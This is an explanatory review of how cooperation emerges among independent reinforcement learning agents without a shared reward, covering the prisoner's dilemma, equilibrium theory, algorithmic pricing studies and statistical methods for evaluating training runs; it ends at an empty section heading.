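# Cooperation among reinforcement learning agents without a shared reward: the evidence and how to test it

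## What would count as cooperation without a shared reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment, and each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) divides work on cooperation in this field into two branches. In a team, all agents receive the same reward, so an agent that raises its own reward raises everyone's. In a mixed-motive setting, each agent has its own reward, and what is good for one may be bad for the others.

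Agents in mixed-motive settings sometimes earn more than the textbook prediction for self-interested players. The most influential case is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which simulated sellers learned to set prices by trial and error and settled well above the competitive level without exchanging messages. Economists call this collusion because buyers pay more, but from the sellers' side it looks like cooperation. It may not be, since high payoffs can also come from poor learning, a signal the agents share by accident, the layout of the environment, or one agent exploiting another. Telling these apart requires some definitions, most of which can be illustrated with one small game.

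### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

Two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff of the agent whose choices label the rows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Put differently, each agent starts with 1, and cooperating costs an agent 1 while giving the other 3.

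A one-shot Nash equilibrium is a choice of actions in a single round from which no agent gains by changing only its own action. The only one in this game is mutual defection, the bottom right cell. Defecting earns an agent 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so an agent that is cooperating always gains 1 by switching. The game is called a dilemma because both agents would prefer the 3 each they get from mutual cooperation to the 1 each they get from mutual defection.

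An above-Nash payoff in this game is an average of more than 1 per round. The payoff alone doesn't show why the agents earned it. One agent's average is also not enough to show cooperation, because an agent that always defects against a partner that always cooperates earns 4 per round while the partner earns 0.

Pricing markets have the same incentive structure. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, two sellers earn 0.223 each if both charge the one-shot equilibrium price of about 1.47, and 0.338 each if both charge the monopoly price of about 1.93 (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022, *Artificial Collusion*). Full collusion raises profit by 51 percent, but a seller facing a high-priced rival can still gain in the short run by undercutting. To compare different games, researchers rescale payoffs or prices into a cooperation index that is 0 at the one-shot Nash level and 1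 at full cooperation.

### How an independent learner learns

An agent's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every situation it can distinguish. These situations are its states. An agent that remembers only the last round of the prisoner's dilemma has four states, one for each cell of the table. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) writes such a policy as five probabilities of cooperating, one for each of the four outcomes of the last round and one for the opening round.

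The agent tries to maximise the sum of its payoffs over time, with later payoffs counting for less. A payoff t rounds away is multiplied by δ^t, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.95, a payoff ten rounds away counts about 60 percent as much as the same payoff now. If δ is 0, only the present round matters.

Much of the evidence on cooperation without a shared reward comes from Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The entry estimates the discounted payoff from taking that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. After each round the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

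Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + δ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the payoff just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate.

Suppose both agents cooperated last round, and one of them now defects. Its old estimate for defecting in that state is 20, the learning rate α is 0.1 and the discount factor δ is 0.9. It receives a reward of 4 and moves to a state where the highest estimate is only 15. The new estimate is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (4 + 0.9 × 15) = 19.75. The estimate for defecting fell slightly despite the high immediate reward, because the state that followed was worth less. If partners can deter one another from defecting at all, a Q-learner would learn this through such updates, without any concept of a partner or of punishment.

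The agent also has to explore. If it always took the action with the highest estimate, it might never try one whose true value is higher. It usually picks an action at random with some small probability ε, and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. In pricing experiments, ε often shrinks towards zero over the run. Learning is slow because each update changes only the visited entry in the table. The prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory needs eight entries, while Calvano and colleagues' sellers, each choosing among 15 prices and remembering both prices from the period before, needed 3,375.

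For a single agent in an environment with fixed rules, Q-learning provably finds the best policy, given enough exploration. That guarantee no longer holds when several agents learn at once. An independent learner updates its policy from its own observations and its own payoff, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this treatment is exactly right only when the other agents' policies are fixed, because the environment changes as they learn. Calvano and colleagues accept that nobody can say in advance whether such agents will settle on stable behavior, or whether that behavior will be optimal, so both have to be checked afterwards.

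### What the agents may see

An agent could have access to its own payoff, the other agents' actions, and the other agents' payoffs. A reward is shared if the training signal includes what other agents or the group earn, so only the others' payoffs can make an agent's reward shared. Seeing a partner's past action does not, because that action is ordinary information about the environment.

*Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013) uses the game theory term "completely uncoupled" for a learning rule in which an agent relies only on its own past actions and the payoffs they brought. Such an agent need not know that other players exist. Under an uncoupled rule, the agent also sees the others' actions and knows its own payoff function, but not theirs. A Q-learner that remembers the last round falls somewhere between these definitions, because it sees what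 its partner did but has to learn its own payoffs by playing.

The game theorists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that there are families of games in which no uncoupled dynamics, where each player adjusts without knowing the others' payoffs, lead to the Nash equilibrium every time. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) explains why with a three-player example. Each player's payoffs contain a number that only she knows, and that number determines how often the next player must choose each action in equilibrium. The next player therefore has to find the right frequencies without knowing the number that determines them. The prisoner's dilemma is easier, because defecting is better whatever the other player does, and an agent can learn this from its own payoffs. Still, the theorem is a good reason not to assume that independent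 learners reach the one-shot equilibrium by default, and that any departure from it is therefore an achievement.

It is less obvious when a reward counts as shared. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) argue that access to other agents' rewards is often unrealistic and implicitly adds cooperation to the setting. Their agents observe only their own payoff and the partner's actions. But each agent swaps the two players' roles in its own value estimates to guess what the partner stands to gain, then adds that guess to its own value.

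If the guess gets full weight in a single round, cooperating with a cooperator scores 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting scores 4 + 0 = 4. Against a defector, cooperating scores 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting scores 1 + 1 = 2, so cooperating scores higher in both cases. No payoff passes between the agents, but the designers have written concern for the partner into the objective. (They also train a hostile policy, with the sign of the guess reversed, for use against partners that exploit.) Cooperation between agents like these is evidence that the design works, but much weaker evidence of what plain self-interested learners would do.

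### Playing the same partner again and again

In most experiments the same agents meet for many rounds, and a policy can respond to what happened before. That changes which outcomes are stable. Take the strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until the other agent defects, then defect for ever. Suppose both agents use it. An agent that keeps cooperating collects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

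An agent that defects today collects 4 at once and 1 in every round after that:

4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, and so

δ ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 1/3.

At δ = 0.2, cooperation is worth 3.75 and defection 4.25, so each agent does better by defecting. At δ = 0.5, the values are 6 and 5, so cooperation is better. At 0.95, the discount factor in Calvano and colleagues' main experiments, they would be 60 and 23. The threat is also credible, because once both agents are defecting, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame-perfect when the strategies remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including those the players never reach.

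When researchers write that agents earned "above Nash", they usually mean that the agents earned more than they would in the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. The outcome may still be a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

Garrido-Merchán draws an awkward lesson for experimenters from the same calculation. He uses a prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 5 instead of 4, which moves the threshold to 1/2. An experiment on that game that finds defection at δ = 0.4 and cooperation at δ = 0.6 has, he argues, measured the threshold and learned nothing about the algorithm. Milder punishment can require more patience. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move and so punishes a single defection only once, needs a discount factor of 2/3 in his version. (With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 the two thresholds happen to coincide at 1/3.)

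Patient agents also need memory to sustain cooperation. An agent that cannot condition its actions on past play cannot reward or punish, so the only equilibrium for two such agents in the repeated dilemma is mutual defection. A known final round also rules out cooperation. Neither agent has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The theory therefore assumes that the game either is endless or might stop after any round. In the second case, δ can stand for the probability that the game continues.

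### Why "they reached an equilibrium" says so little

Grim trigger supports far more than mutual cooperation. The folk theorem, which Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in a standard form in 1986, describes how much more. A pair of payoffs is feasible if the agents can produce it as an average over the cells of the table. It is individually rational if each agent gets more than the minimum the other could hold it to. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, since an agent can always defect. If the agents see each other's actions and can condition on a common random signal, every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium once the agents are patient enough. Without the common signal, they can still get arbitrarily close to any such pair.

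That includes (3, 3), but also (1.01, 1.01), where the agents defect almost all the time. It also includes lopsided bargains. For example, both agents could cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds agent A defects and agent B cooperates. A then averages 3.5 and B averages 1.5. If any deviation triggers permanent defection, neither agent can gain by deviating, provided δ is above roughly 0.77. B gets half of what it would under full cooperation, but still more than the 1 it would get under permanent defection, so it keeps to the pattern. A could average up to about 3.66 in such a bargain while leaving B just above 1.

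Garrido-Merchán concludes that the statement "the agents reached an equilibrium" of this game is almost uninformative, because it rules out so little. We also need to know which equilibrium they reached and why. That depends on the learning rule, how much the agents remember, and how heavily they discount future rewards.

Requiring that the agents *learned* their equilibrium does little to narrow the possible outcomes. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a folk theorem for independent Q-learners. Almost any feasible, individually rational payoffs have a strict equilibrium close to them, meaning one where every deviation lowers the deviator's payoff. If the learners' tables start near enough to the values that match that equilibrium, and the learning steps are small enough, then with high probability the learners never leave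 it.

The result is local. It shows that learners already close to a cooperative equilibrium can stay there, but it gives no reason to expect learners to reach one from an arbitrary start. The 2024 paper on learning-aware policy gradients describes cooperative equilibria of the repeated dilemma as notoriously hard to reach by self-interested reward maximisation. So when a run does end in cooperation, the existence of a suitable equilibrium does not explain how the learners got there.

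### Three claims of rising strength

Reports of cooperation among learners conflate three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that every agent's payoff is above the one-shot Nash level. A stronger claim adds that no agent could gain by deviating. The strongest adds that each agent has its own cooperative rule, which also works with partners it has never encountered.

Agents can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. Two agents that always cooperate earn 3 each, well above the Nash payoff, but they are not in equilibrium, because either could earn 4 by defecting and would not be punished. A researcher who looked only at payoffs could not distinguish them from a pair using grim trigger. They would also still earn 3 after swapping partners with another such pair, so success with strangers is not by itself evidence of stability. Two agents that always defect are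 in equilibrium but earn no more than the Nash payoff. A researcher making a stronger claim therefore has to show that the weaker ones hold too.

The lopsided timetable shows that an agent can be in equilibrium with one partner without having learned a rule that works with others. Suppose two training runs each produce a pair that follows the timetable, and a researcher matches the favoured agent from one run with the favoured agent from the other. Both cooperate in the first round. In the second, both defect, each expecting the other to cooperate. Each treats the other's defection as a breach, and they earn 1 a round from then on. Neither agent has changed, and each was in perfect equilibrium with its old partner, but each had learned only a convention for playing with that partner.

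Checking a pair for profitable deviations is straightforward in principle, because freezing one agent's policy leaves the other with an ordinary single-agent problem. The best-response gain is how much more an agent could earn by playing optimally against its partner's frozen policy. A rematching test checks portability by pairing frozen agents from different training runs.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, ran both checks on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in a replication of Calvano and colleagues' market. The weakest claim held up well, with prices averaging 0.668 on the scale from the one-shot Nash price to the monopoly price. The equilibrium claim failed in 1,023 of the pairs, where at least one seller could have earned more by deviating. The best deviation raised profit by 17.5 percent on average. This test is severe, because a pair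 fails if either seller has any profitable deviation, however small. Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their sessions reached a Nash equilibrium along the path the sellers actually followed, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute that figure. After rematching, the average price on the same scale fell to 0.134, so the high payoffs in the original pairs were not enough to show that the sellers were cooperative agents.

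Researchers disagree on how much of this to call "collusion". Calvano and colleagues require a scheme of reward and punishment that makes it worthwhile to keep prices high, since high prices alone could result from a failure to optimise. They cite earlier simulations by the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which firms raised prices by restricting output. The firms restricted output even more when they had no memory and no regard for the future, conditions under which collusion either cannot work or cannot be an equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues also reserve "collusive equilibrium" for strategies that can be interpreted as rewarding and punishing, but they doubt that Q-learners reliably find them. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level, while acknowledging that such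 prices are not the same thing as collusion. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) identifies at least three phenomena under the name: sellers that estimate demand as if they had no rival, learners without memory that come to charge high prices together, and learners that remember past prices and punish cuts.

Implicit cooperation here means that every agent gets an above-Nash payoff because of how the agents respond to each other, with no shared reward, agreement or message. Requiring the payoffs to come from these responses excludes the two unconditional cooperators, as well as learners that do well only because they never discovered that defecting earns more. The agents don't have to reach a perfect equilibrium, so a pair that deters most deviations but misses one could still qualify, though as a weaker case than a pair that deters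 them all. The split doesn't have to be fair either. The agents on the lopsided timetable qualify, if uncomfortably, since both earn more than 1 and each keeps to the arrangement because of how the other would respond to a deviation.

Other authors use "implicit cooperation" more loosely. *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026), on local energy markets, applies it to agents that receive system-wide indicators of market and grid health, and whose rewards depend partly on how the whole system performs. That is a shared reward, even though the agents never communicate. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, report "implicit cooperation via structural incentives" on a test platform where the user can set the training reward to private, integrated or cooperative. Only the private setting excludes the partner's payoff from the training reward.

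## How is cooperation above the Nash level measured across training runs?

Even the weakest claim, that every agent earns more than the one-shot Nash payoff, takes some care to establish. Researchers usually start by rescaling payoffs into the cooperation index:

index = (payoff − Nash payoff) / (full-cooperation payoff − Nash payoff)

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the score is (payoff − 1) / 2, so an agent averaging 2.6 per round scores 0.8. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1. An agent that always defects against an unconditional cooperator scores 1.5, and its partner scores −0.5.

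Pricing studies calculate an index by rescaling either prices or profits, and the results differ because profit barely changes as the price nears the monopoly level. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, found that one change to a simulated market raised the index by 0.27 when it was based on profits and by 0.17 when it was based on prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reported an average of 0.668 based on prices, which can't be compared directly with an index based on profits.

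### Random play does not score zero

Agents that have learned nothing usually don't score 0. If both choose at random with equal probability, the four outcomes in the table are equally likely. Each agent then averages (3 + 0 + 4 + 1) / 4 = 2, for an index of 0.5. A reader who takes 0 to mean "no cooperation" would therefore mistake random play for half of full cooperation.

Each cooperative act in this game raises the agents' joint payoff by 2. The pair's average index therefore equals the share of actions that are cooperative, and very different histories can produce the same score:

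| What happens | Average payoffs | Pair's index |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents choose at random | 2 and 2 | 0.5 |
| The agents take turns defecting on each other | 2 and 2 | 0.5 |
| One always defects, the other always cooperates | 4 and 0 | 0.5 |
| Half the runs end in full cooperation, half in full defection | 2 and 2 | 0.5 |

The score for random play depends on the game. It rises to 0.625 if the temptation payoff is 5 instead of 4, and it is 0.378 in the market that Arslan and colleagues simulated. Their sellers' starting value tables already favoured a price that scores 0.39, so a final score of 0.4 would be well above Nash but hardly different from where the sellers began.

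A report needs to compare scores with both the Nash level and random play. For example, two agents that score 0.3 in the prisoner's dilemma are above the Nash level but below random play, so they may have started at random and be partway through learning to defect.

Learning can also leave a group worse off than random behavior. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) placed 640 agents on a ring, where some produced a resource that all of them consumed. Each agent learned where to move from its own payoff. When producers and non-producers learned at the same rate, total welfare was 1,977, compared with 2,199 when everyone moved at random. The producers had gathered around the richest spots, and the crowding reduced welfare by more than the extra resource raised it, even though the clustering looks cooperative on a map.

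When agents face opponents as well as partners, the random baseline should face the same opponents. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of predators to hunt prey that were also learning. They compared each trained pair with random predators chasing the same trained prey, so that prey that were easy to catch would not make the predators look coordinated. They note that a leading evaluation protocol for cooperative multi-agent learning (Gorsane and colleagues, 2022) compares methods only with one another, not with a random baseline.

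### Actions and payoffs

The share of cooperative actions and the payoff index are equal in the standard matrix but differ in most other games. For example, with a temptation payoff of 5, two agents that take turns defecting average 2.5 each, so their share of cooperative actions is 0.5 but their payoff index is 0.75.

In richer environments, researchers also have to decide which actions count as cooperative. The test suite *SocialJax* (2025) measures behavior or its effects on the environment, alongside the group's returns. Such measures can mislead when used alone. On the smaller of Atif and colleagues' two grids, trained predators were together at a capture more often than random ones in 20 of 24 combinations of learning method and physical limits. Only two of the 24 combinations produced a pair that gained more from hunting together than its members' results with random partners would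 predict. Two predators that each chase the nearest prey will often arrive together without any teamwork.

Payoffs have the opposite weakness, because a low payoff can mean either that agents fail to cooperate or that they are bad at the task. Reporting both measures therefore helps, as does reporting the payoff of the worst-off agent. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) lists that payoff beside the group total because a total can hide one agent's low payoff.

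### During training or afterwards

Payoffs earned during training reflect both what the agents have learned and the random actions they take to explore. Suppose each agent acts at random in 10 percent of rounds. Two agents that otherwise always defect will score 0.05, and two that otherwise always cooperate will score 0.95. Two agents using grim trigger would score 1 without exploration, but with it they will end up near 0.05, because the first accidental defection permanently ends their cooperation.

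Researchers separate the two by freezing the policies after training and letting the agents play on. Zhang and Zhao started their frozen agents from positions not used in training, kept 1 percent of actions random, and counted payoffs only from the second half of each evaluation. Arslan and colleagues removed random actions entirely and let each pair of sellers settle for 40 rounds from each of four starting histories. Atif and colleagues evaluated their predators twice, once with 10 percent random moves and once with none. The only two cases of coordination they had found on the smaller grid disappeared when no moves were random. A frozen-policy result is hard to interpret unless the report gives the share of random actions.

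Training scores are a poor substitute for evaluation scores. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), which studies single agents learning to reach goals on a grid, reports two runs that differed only in their seeds. One had a success rate of 0.46 in training and 0.53 at evaluation, while the other had 0.39 in training and 0.67 at evaluation.

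Researchers must also choose whether to average cooperation over all of training or report its final level. Faster learning raises the average even if the final level is the same. Arslan and colleagues tested whether sellers that keep the same partner reach higher prices, in one version where they could see the rival's prices and one where they could not. The effect on the index differed between the two versions by only 0.04 when averaged over training, but by 0.36 at the last checkpoint. With visible prices, the final effect was 0.15, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.46, so much of the average effect in that version came from how fast prices rose.

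The final level of cooperation depends on when the researcher stops training. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) describes independent Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma that appear to have settled on mutual cooperation after 100,000 steps, but this phase is temporary. Other runs begin to oscillate only after millions of steps. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) reviews evidence that the length of an experiment can change which algorithm performs best, and agrees with earlier methodological work that the research question should determine the length. To support a claim that cooperation is stable, researchers therefore need to continue training well past the point where the curve flattens and show the whole curve.

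Castro also asks researchers to state the discount factors used in training and in scoring. The two usually differ, since agents maximise discounted payoffs while reports average the payoffs without discounting. At δ = 0.2, an agent facing grim trigger gets a higher discounted payoff by defecting, even though that lowers its long-run average from 3 to 1. A low index in that case shows that the agent learned to maximise its training objective.

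### One run is one observation

If a researcher trains 20 pairs of agents for 100,000 rounds each, the two million rounds give a sample size of only 20, because all the rounds in a run come from the same two agents learning from each other. An early accident, such as both agents happening to cooperate several times in a row, may decide how the whole run ends. Only a run with a new seed repeats that early period independently.

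Treating dependent observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends reducing each run to one number and calculating every average and interval from those numbers. If 12 of the 20 runs end at an index of 1 and 8 at 0, the standard error of the mean is about 0.11. Treating all two million rounds as independent would make it about 300 times smaller.

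More data from the same training runs can't substitute for additional runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated comparisons of two training methods and calculated 95 percent intervals that ignored the variation between runs. When that variation was large, the intervals contained the true difference only about 53 percent of the time. Adding runs didn't help, because the calculation still ignored the variation and only produced narrower intervals. Checkpoints can't substitute for runs either. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns against planning an experiment around how much a score fluctuates within one run, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives the same warning about pooling results from several checkpoints.

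If agents change partners during training, the whole population counts as one observation, because each agent's learning affects the others. Arslan and colleagues therefore reduced each run, in which four agents traded in 16 markets, to one number. Results from rematching agents after training are also far from independent. Twenty runs allow 380 pairings of a first agent from one run with a second agent from another, but each agent appears in 19 of them.

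*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that in 2018 Henderson and colleagues changed only the random seed and got learning curves that did not overlap. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that comparing averages of five runs per game, on a standard set of Atari games, would make a worthless change look beneficial more than half the time.

### Results with two peaks

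Learners in repeated games often settle into either cooperation or defection, since each can sustain itself, so the mean across runs may not resemble any single run. If 12 of 20 runs end at an index of 1 and eight end at 0, the mean is 0.6, and a new run has roughly a 60 percent chance of full cooperation. The researcher then needs to explain why some runs succeed and others fail. If all 20 runs end at 0.6, the mean is the same, but every pair cooperates partially, and the researcher should ask what kind of policy produces that.

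With few runs, the mean is also unstable when results cluster around two values. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a control task in which a run either succeeds with a score near −130 or fails with a score of exactly −200. Three runs of one program included two failures and averaged −178.6. Ten runs of the same program also included two failures but averaged −144.9.

The usual robust statistics don't solve this. Agarwal and colleagues proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs before averaging. For the 12 successes and eight failures, this leaves seven ones and three zeros, which average 0.7, while the median is 1. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports a task on which four of ten runs scored around 0.09 and the other six around 0.80. The sample is small, and a formal test gave only weak evidence of two peaks (p = 0.07). The paper rejects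 the ordinary mean for such data and reports an interquartile mean of 0.56, but that value also falls between the peaks.

A better summary separates the probability that a run succeeds from the performance of the successful runs, as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) does for language models trained from different seeds. For cooperation, a researcher would fix a threshold in advance, say an index of 0.8, then report how many runs exceed it and how high those runs score. The proportion of runs above the threshold should have a confidence interval designed for proportions. For 12 successes in 20 runs, the exact 95 percent interval is 36 to 81 percent.

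Every run should appear in a figure, for example as a dot on a plot with one agent's payoff on each axis. Full cooperation would appear at (3, 3), mutual defection at (1, 1), and exploitation at (4, 0) or (0, 4). Random play and turn-taking would both appear at (2, 2), so the agents' actions should be reported alongside the plot to distinguish them.

### How many runs are enough

If ten out of ten training runs end in cooperation, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is still about 26 percent. At that failure rate, ten successes in a row would happen about 5 percent of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. The bound falls to 14 percent with 20 successes out of 20, and to 5 percent with 59 out of 59. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports this kind of uncertainty for a case where all 50 runs succeeded. Its two-sided interval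 for the chance that a new run would succeed began at 92.9 percent.

Common ways of calculating confidence intervals fail when every run gives the same result. The bootstrap, for example, repeatedly draws runs from the observed sample and checks how much the mean varies. If all ten runs scored 1, every resample also averages 1 and the interval has no width. A milder form of the problem appears in *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated control tasks. On two of its eight tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20 because the first runs happened to agree.

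Showing that cooperation can happen at all takes few runs, since one well-checked example is enough. Comparing two conditions takes many more. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5 percent significance level, the standard approximation is

runs per condition ≈ 2 × (2.8 × σ / d)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. With σ = 0.05, *What Broke & Why* calculates that 16 runs per condition are enough to detect a gain of 5 percentage points, while a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

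Two-peaked results require many more runs, because σ can be close to 0.5. Distinguishing a condition in which 60 percent of runs cooperate from one in which 80 percent do takes about 80 runs per condition. Krishnamachari suggests at least ten runs and calls 30 comfortable. Thirty would be plenty if every run ended near the same level, but far too few for that comparison. A small pilot can show which case applies, although its estimate of σ will be rough. Hundreds of runs are often feasible for the small tabular games in this field, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used 1,024 pairs.

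### Comparing conditions fairly

Running both conditions on the same seeds can save many runs. With n seeds, pairing reduces the variance of the difference between the two means by 2/n times the covariance of the paired outcomes, so it helps when a seed that does well in one condition tends to do well in the other. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this in a simulated economy of 100 households whose government learned a tax policy, with and without a basic income. Over 22 seeds, the correlation between outcomes in the two conditions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. With one training goal, the estimated effect on wealth inequality was −0.039. The paired interval was −0.052 to −0.027, while the unpaired interval was −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

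Sharma's tentative explanation is that the seed selects one of a few broad outcomes and the policy change only adjusts the details. This may not hold in repeated dilemmas, where a small change could switch a run from cooperation to defection. Researchers therefore have to measure the correlation between paired runs. If it is negative, pairing makes the estimate less precise.

Pairing runs by seed also doesn't make a small sample of successes and failures conclusive. Suppose 12 of 20 seeds cooperate in one condition, and the same 12 plus four others cooperate in the second. Only the four seeds that changed provide evidence of a difference. If the conditions were equivalent, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight, so this is weak evidence. With every change in the same direction, it would take six changed seeds to bring that probability below 5 percent.

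Tuning can also bias results, because the best of many settings may only have been lucky. Suppose cooperation emerges in 30 percent of runs whatever the settings, and a researcher tries 20 settings on three seeds each. There is about a 42 percent chance that at least one setting will show cooperation in all three runs. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing settings on one set of seeds and reporting results from another, as *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. In *RLDISCOVER*, the selected programs scored below their selection scores on seven of nine tasks when they were run again independently.

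With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. To guard against this, researchers can choose the smallest effect that would matter before seeing the data. Arslan and colleagues set it at 0.10 on the index and defined four possible outcomes: a substantial effect, a precise null, a reversed effect and an inconclusive result. A nonsignificant result can then count as evidence of no important difference only if the interval is narrow enough.

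Many training runs are needed to support a negative claim such as "removing memory makes no difference to cooperation". Knopov and Shvai examined an earlier study that tried to show that two training methods performed equally well, using two runs of each. Even if the methods did perform equally well, two runs of each had about a 3 percent chance of showing it, and an 80 percent chance required twelve runs of each. By their formula, it would take about 69 runs per condition to show that two conditions differ by less than 0.10 on the cooperation index when the standard deviation across runs is 0.2.

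Researchers are less tempted to explain every result afterwards if they write down predictions as well as thresholds in advance. Atif and colleagues recorded twelve time-stamped predictions before they measured any coordination in trained agents, and used a script to score the results. The data refuted five of the eleven predictions they report, including that predators would coordinate more when the prey could outrun them.

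## Do independent learners that remember past moves learn to cooperate?

For about two decades, researchers usually concluded that independent learners that remember past moves do not learn to cooperate. In 1996, Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites trained Q-learners on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The learners found the best reply to a partner that always played tit-for-tat. They struggled to reach cooperation with another learner, although those with longer memories and exploration periods did better.

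In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues turned the dilemma into simple video games for deep Q-learners, which use a neural network instead of a table of estimates. In one game, two agents collected apples and could fire a beam that briefly removed the other from play. They learned to fire more often when apples were scarce. In a hunting game, agents learned to hunt together more often when joint captures gave a larger reward. A year later, Jakob Foerster and colleagues tested learners that adjust the probabilities of their actions directly and remember only the previous round. These agents averaged −1.98 per round in a version of the dilemma where the reward is −2 for mutual defection and −1 for mutual cooperation, which gives a cooperation index of about 0.02.

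The more recent *SocialJax* test suite compares the same kind of learner trained on each agent's own reward and on the group's common reward. Agents trained on their own reward generally behaved more selfishly and earned less as a group. The common-reward condition is a useful control for skill, because agents that do well in it must be capable of the task.

All of these results come from particular learners after a particular amount of training, so they don't show whether agents that see only their own payoff could learn to cooperate under other conditions.

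### The Pavlov strategy

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learning can lead from constant defection to stable cooperation. The learned strategy is called Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift". A Pavlov player repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 4 and switches if it earned 0 or 1, so it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round.

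The table compares Pavlov with four other strategies that need only one round of memory. C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

| Last round | Always defect | Lose-shift | Pavlov | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | D | D | C | C | C |
| Only the partner defected | D | D | D | D | D |
| Only this agent defected | D | D | D | D | C |
| Both defected | D | C | C | D | D |

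Pavlov players recover quickly from mistakes, unlike players using grim trigger. If one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and cooperate in the round after that.

The same quick recovery makes Pavlov's punishment mild, so it takes more patience to deter defection. Suppose both players have been cooperating in the standard matrix, and one considers defecting once. It would earn 4 now and 1 in the next round, when both defect, before returning to 3 a round. If it keeps cooperating, it earns 3 in both rounds. Cooperating is better when

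3 + 3δ > 4 + δ,

which gives δ > (4 − 3) / (3 − 1) = 1/2. In general, the discount factor has to exceed the gain from defecting on a cooperator, divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Grim trigger needed only 1/3 in the same matrix.

The player has no reason to deviate in the other situations either. After mutual defection, a Pavlov partner cooperates next, so the comparison is the same as above. After a round in which only one player defected, the partner defects next, so defecting too earns 1 instead of 0 and brings cooperation back sooner.

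Bertrand and colleagues look for fixed points, meaning policies that the agents' own value estimates would continue to support if both agents followed them. With one round of memory and both agents using the same strategy, only three policies qualify: always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov. Tit-for-tat fails because an agent that cooperated last round can expect a tit-for-tat partner to cooperate now, whatever the partner did last round. The agent therefore has the same prospects after mutual cooperation as after the partner alone defected, but tit-for-tat requires it to cooperate in the first case and defect in the second. The estimates could support both moves only if the two had exactly equal estimated values.

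### From defection to cooperation

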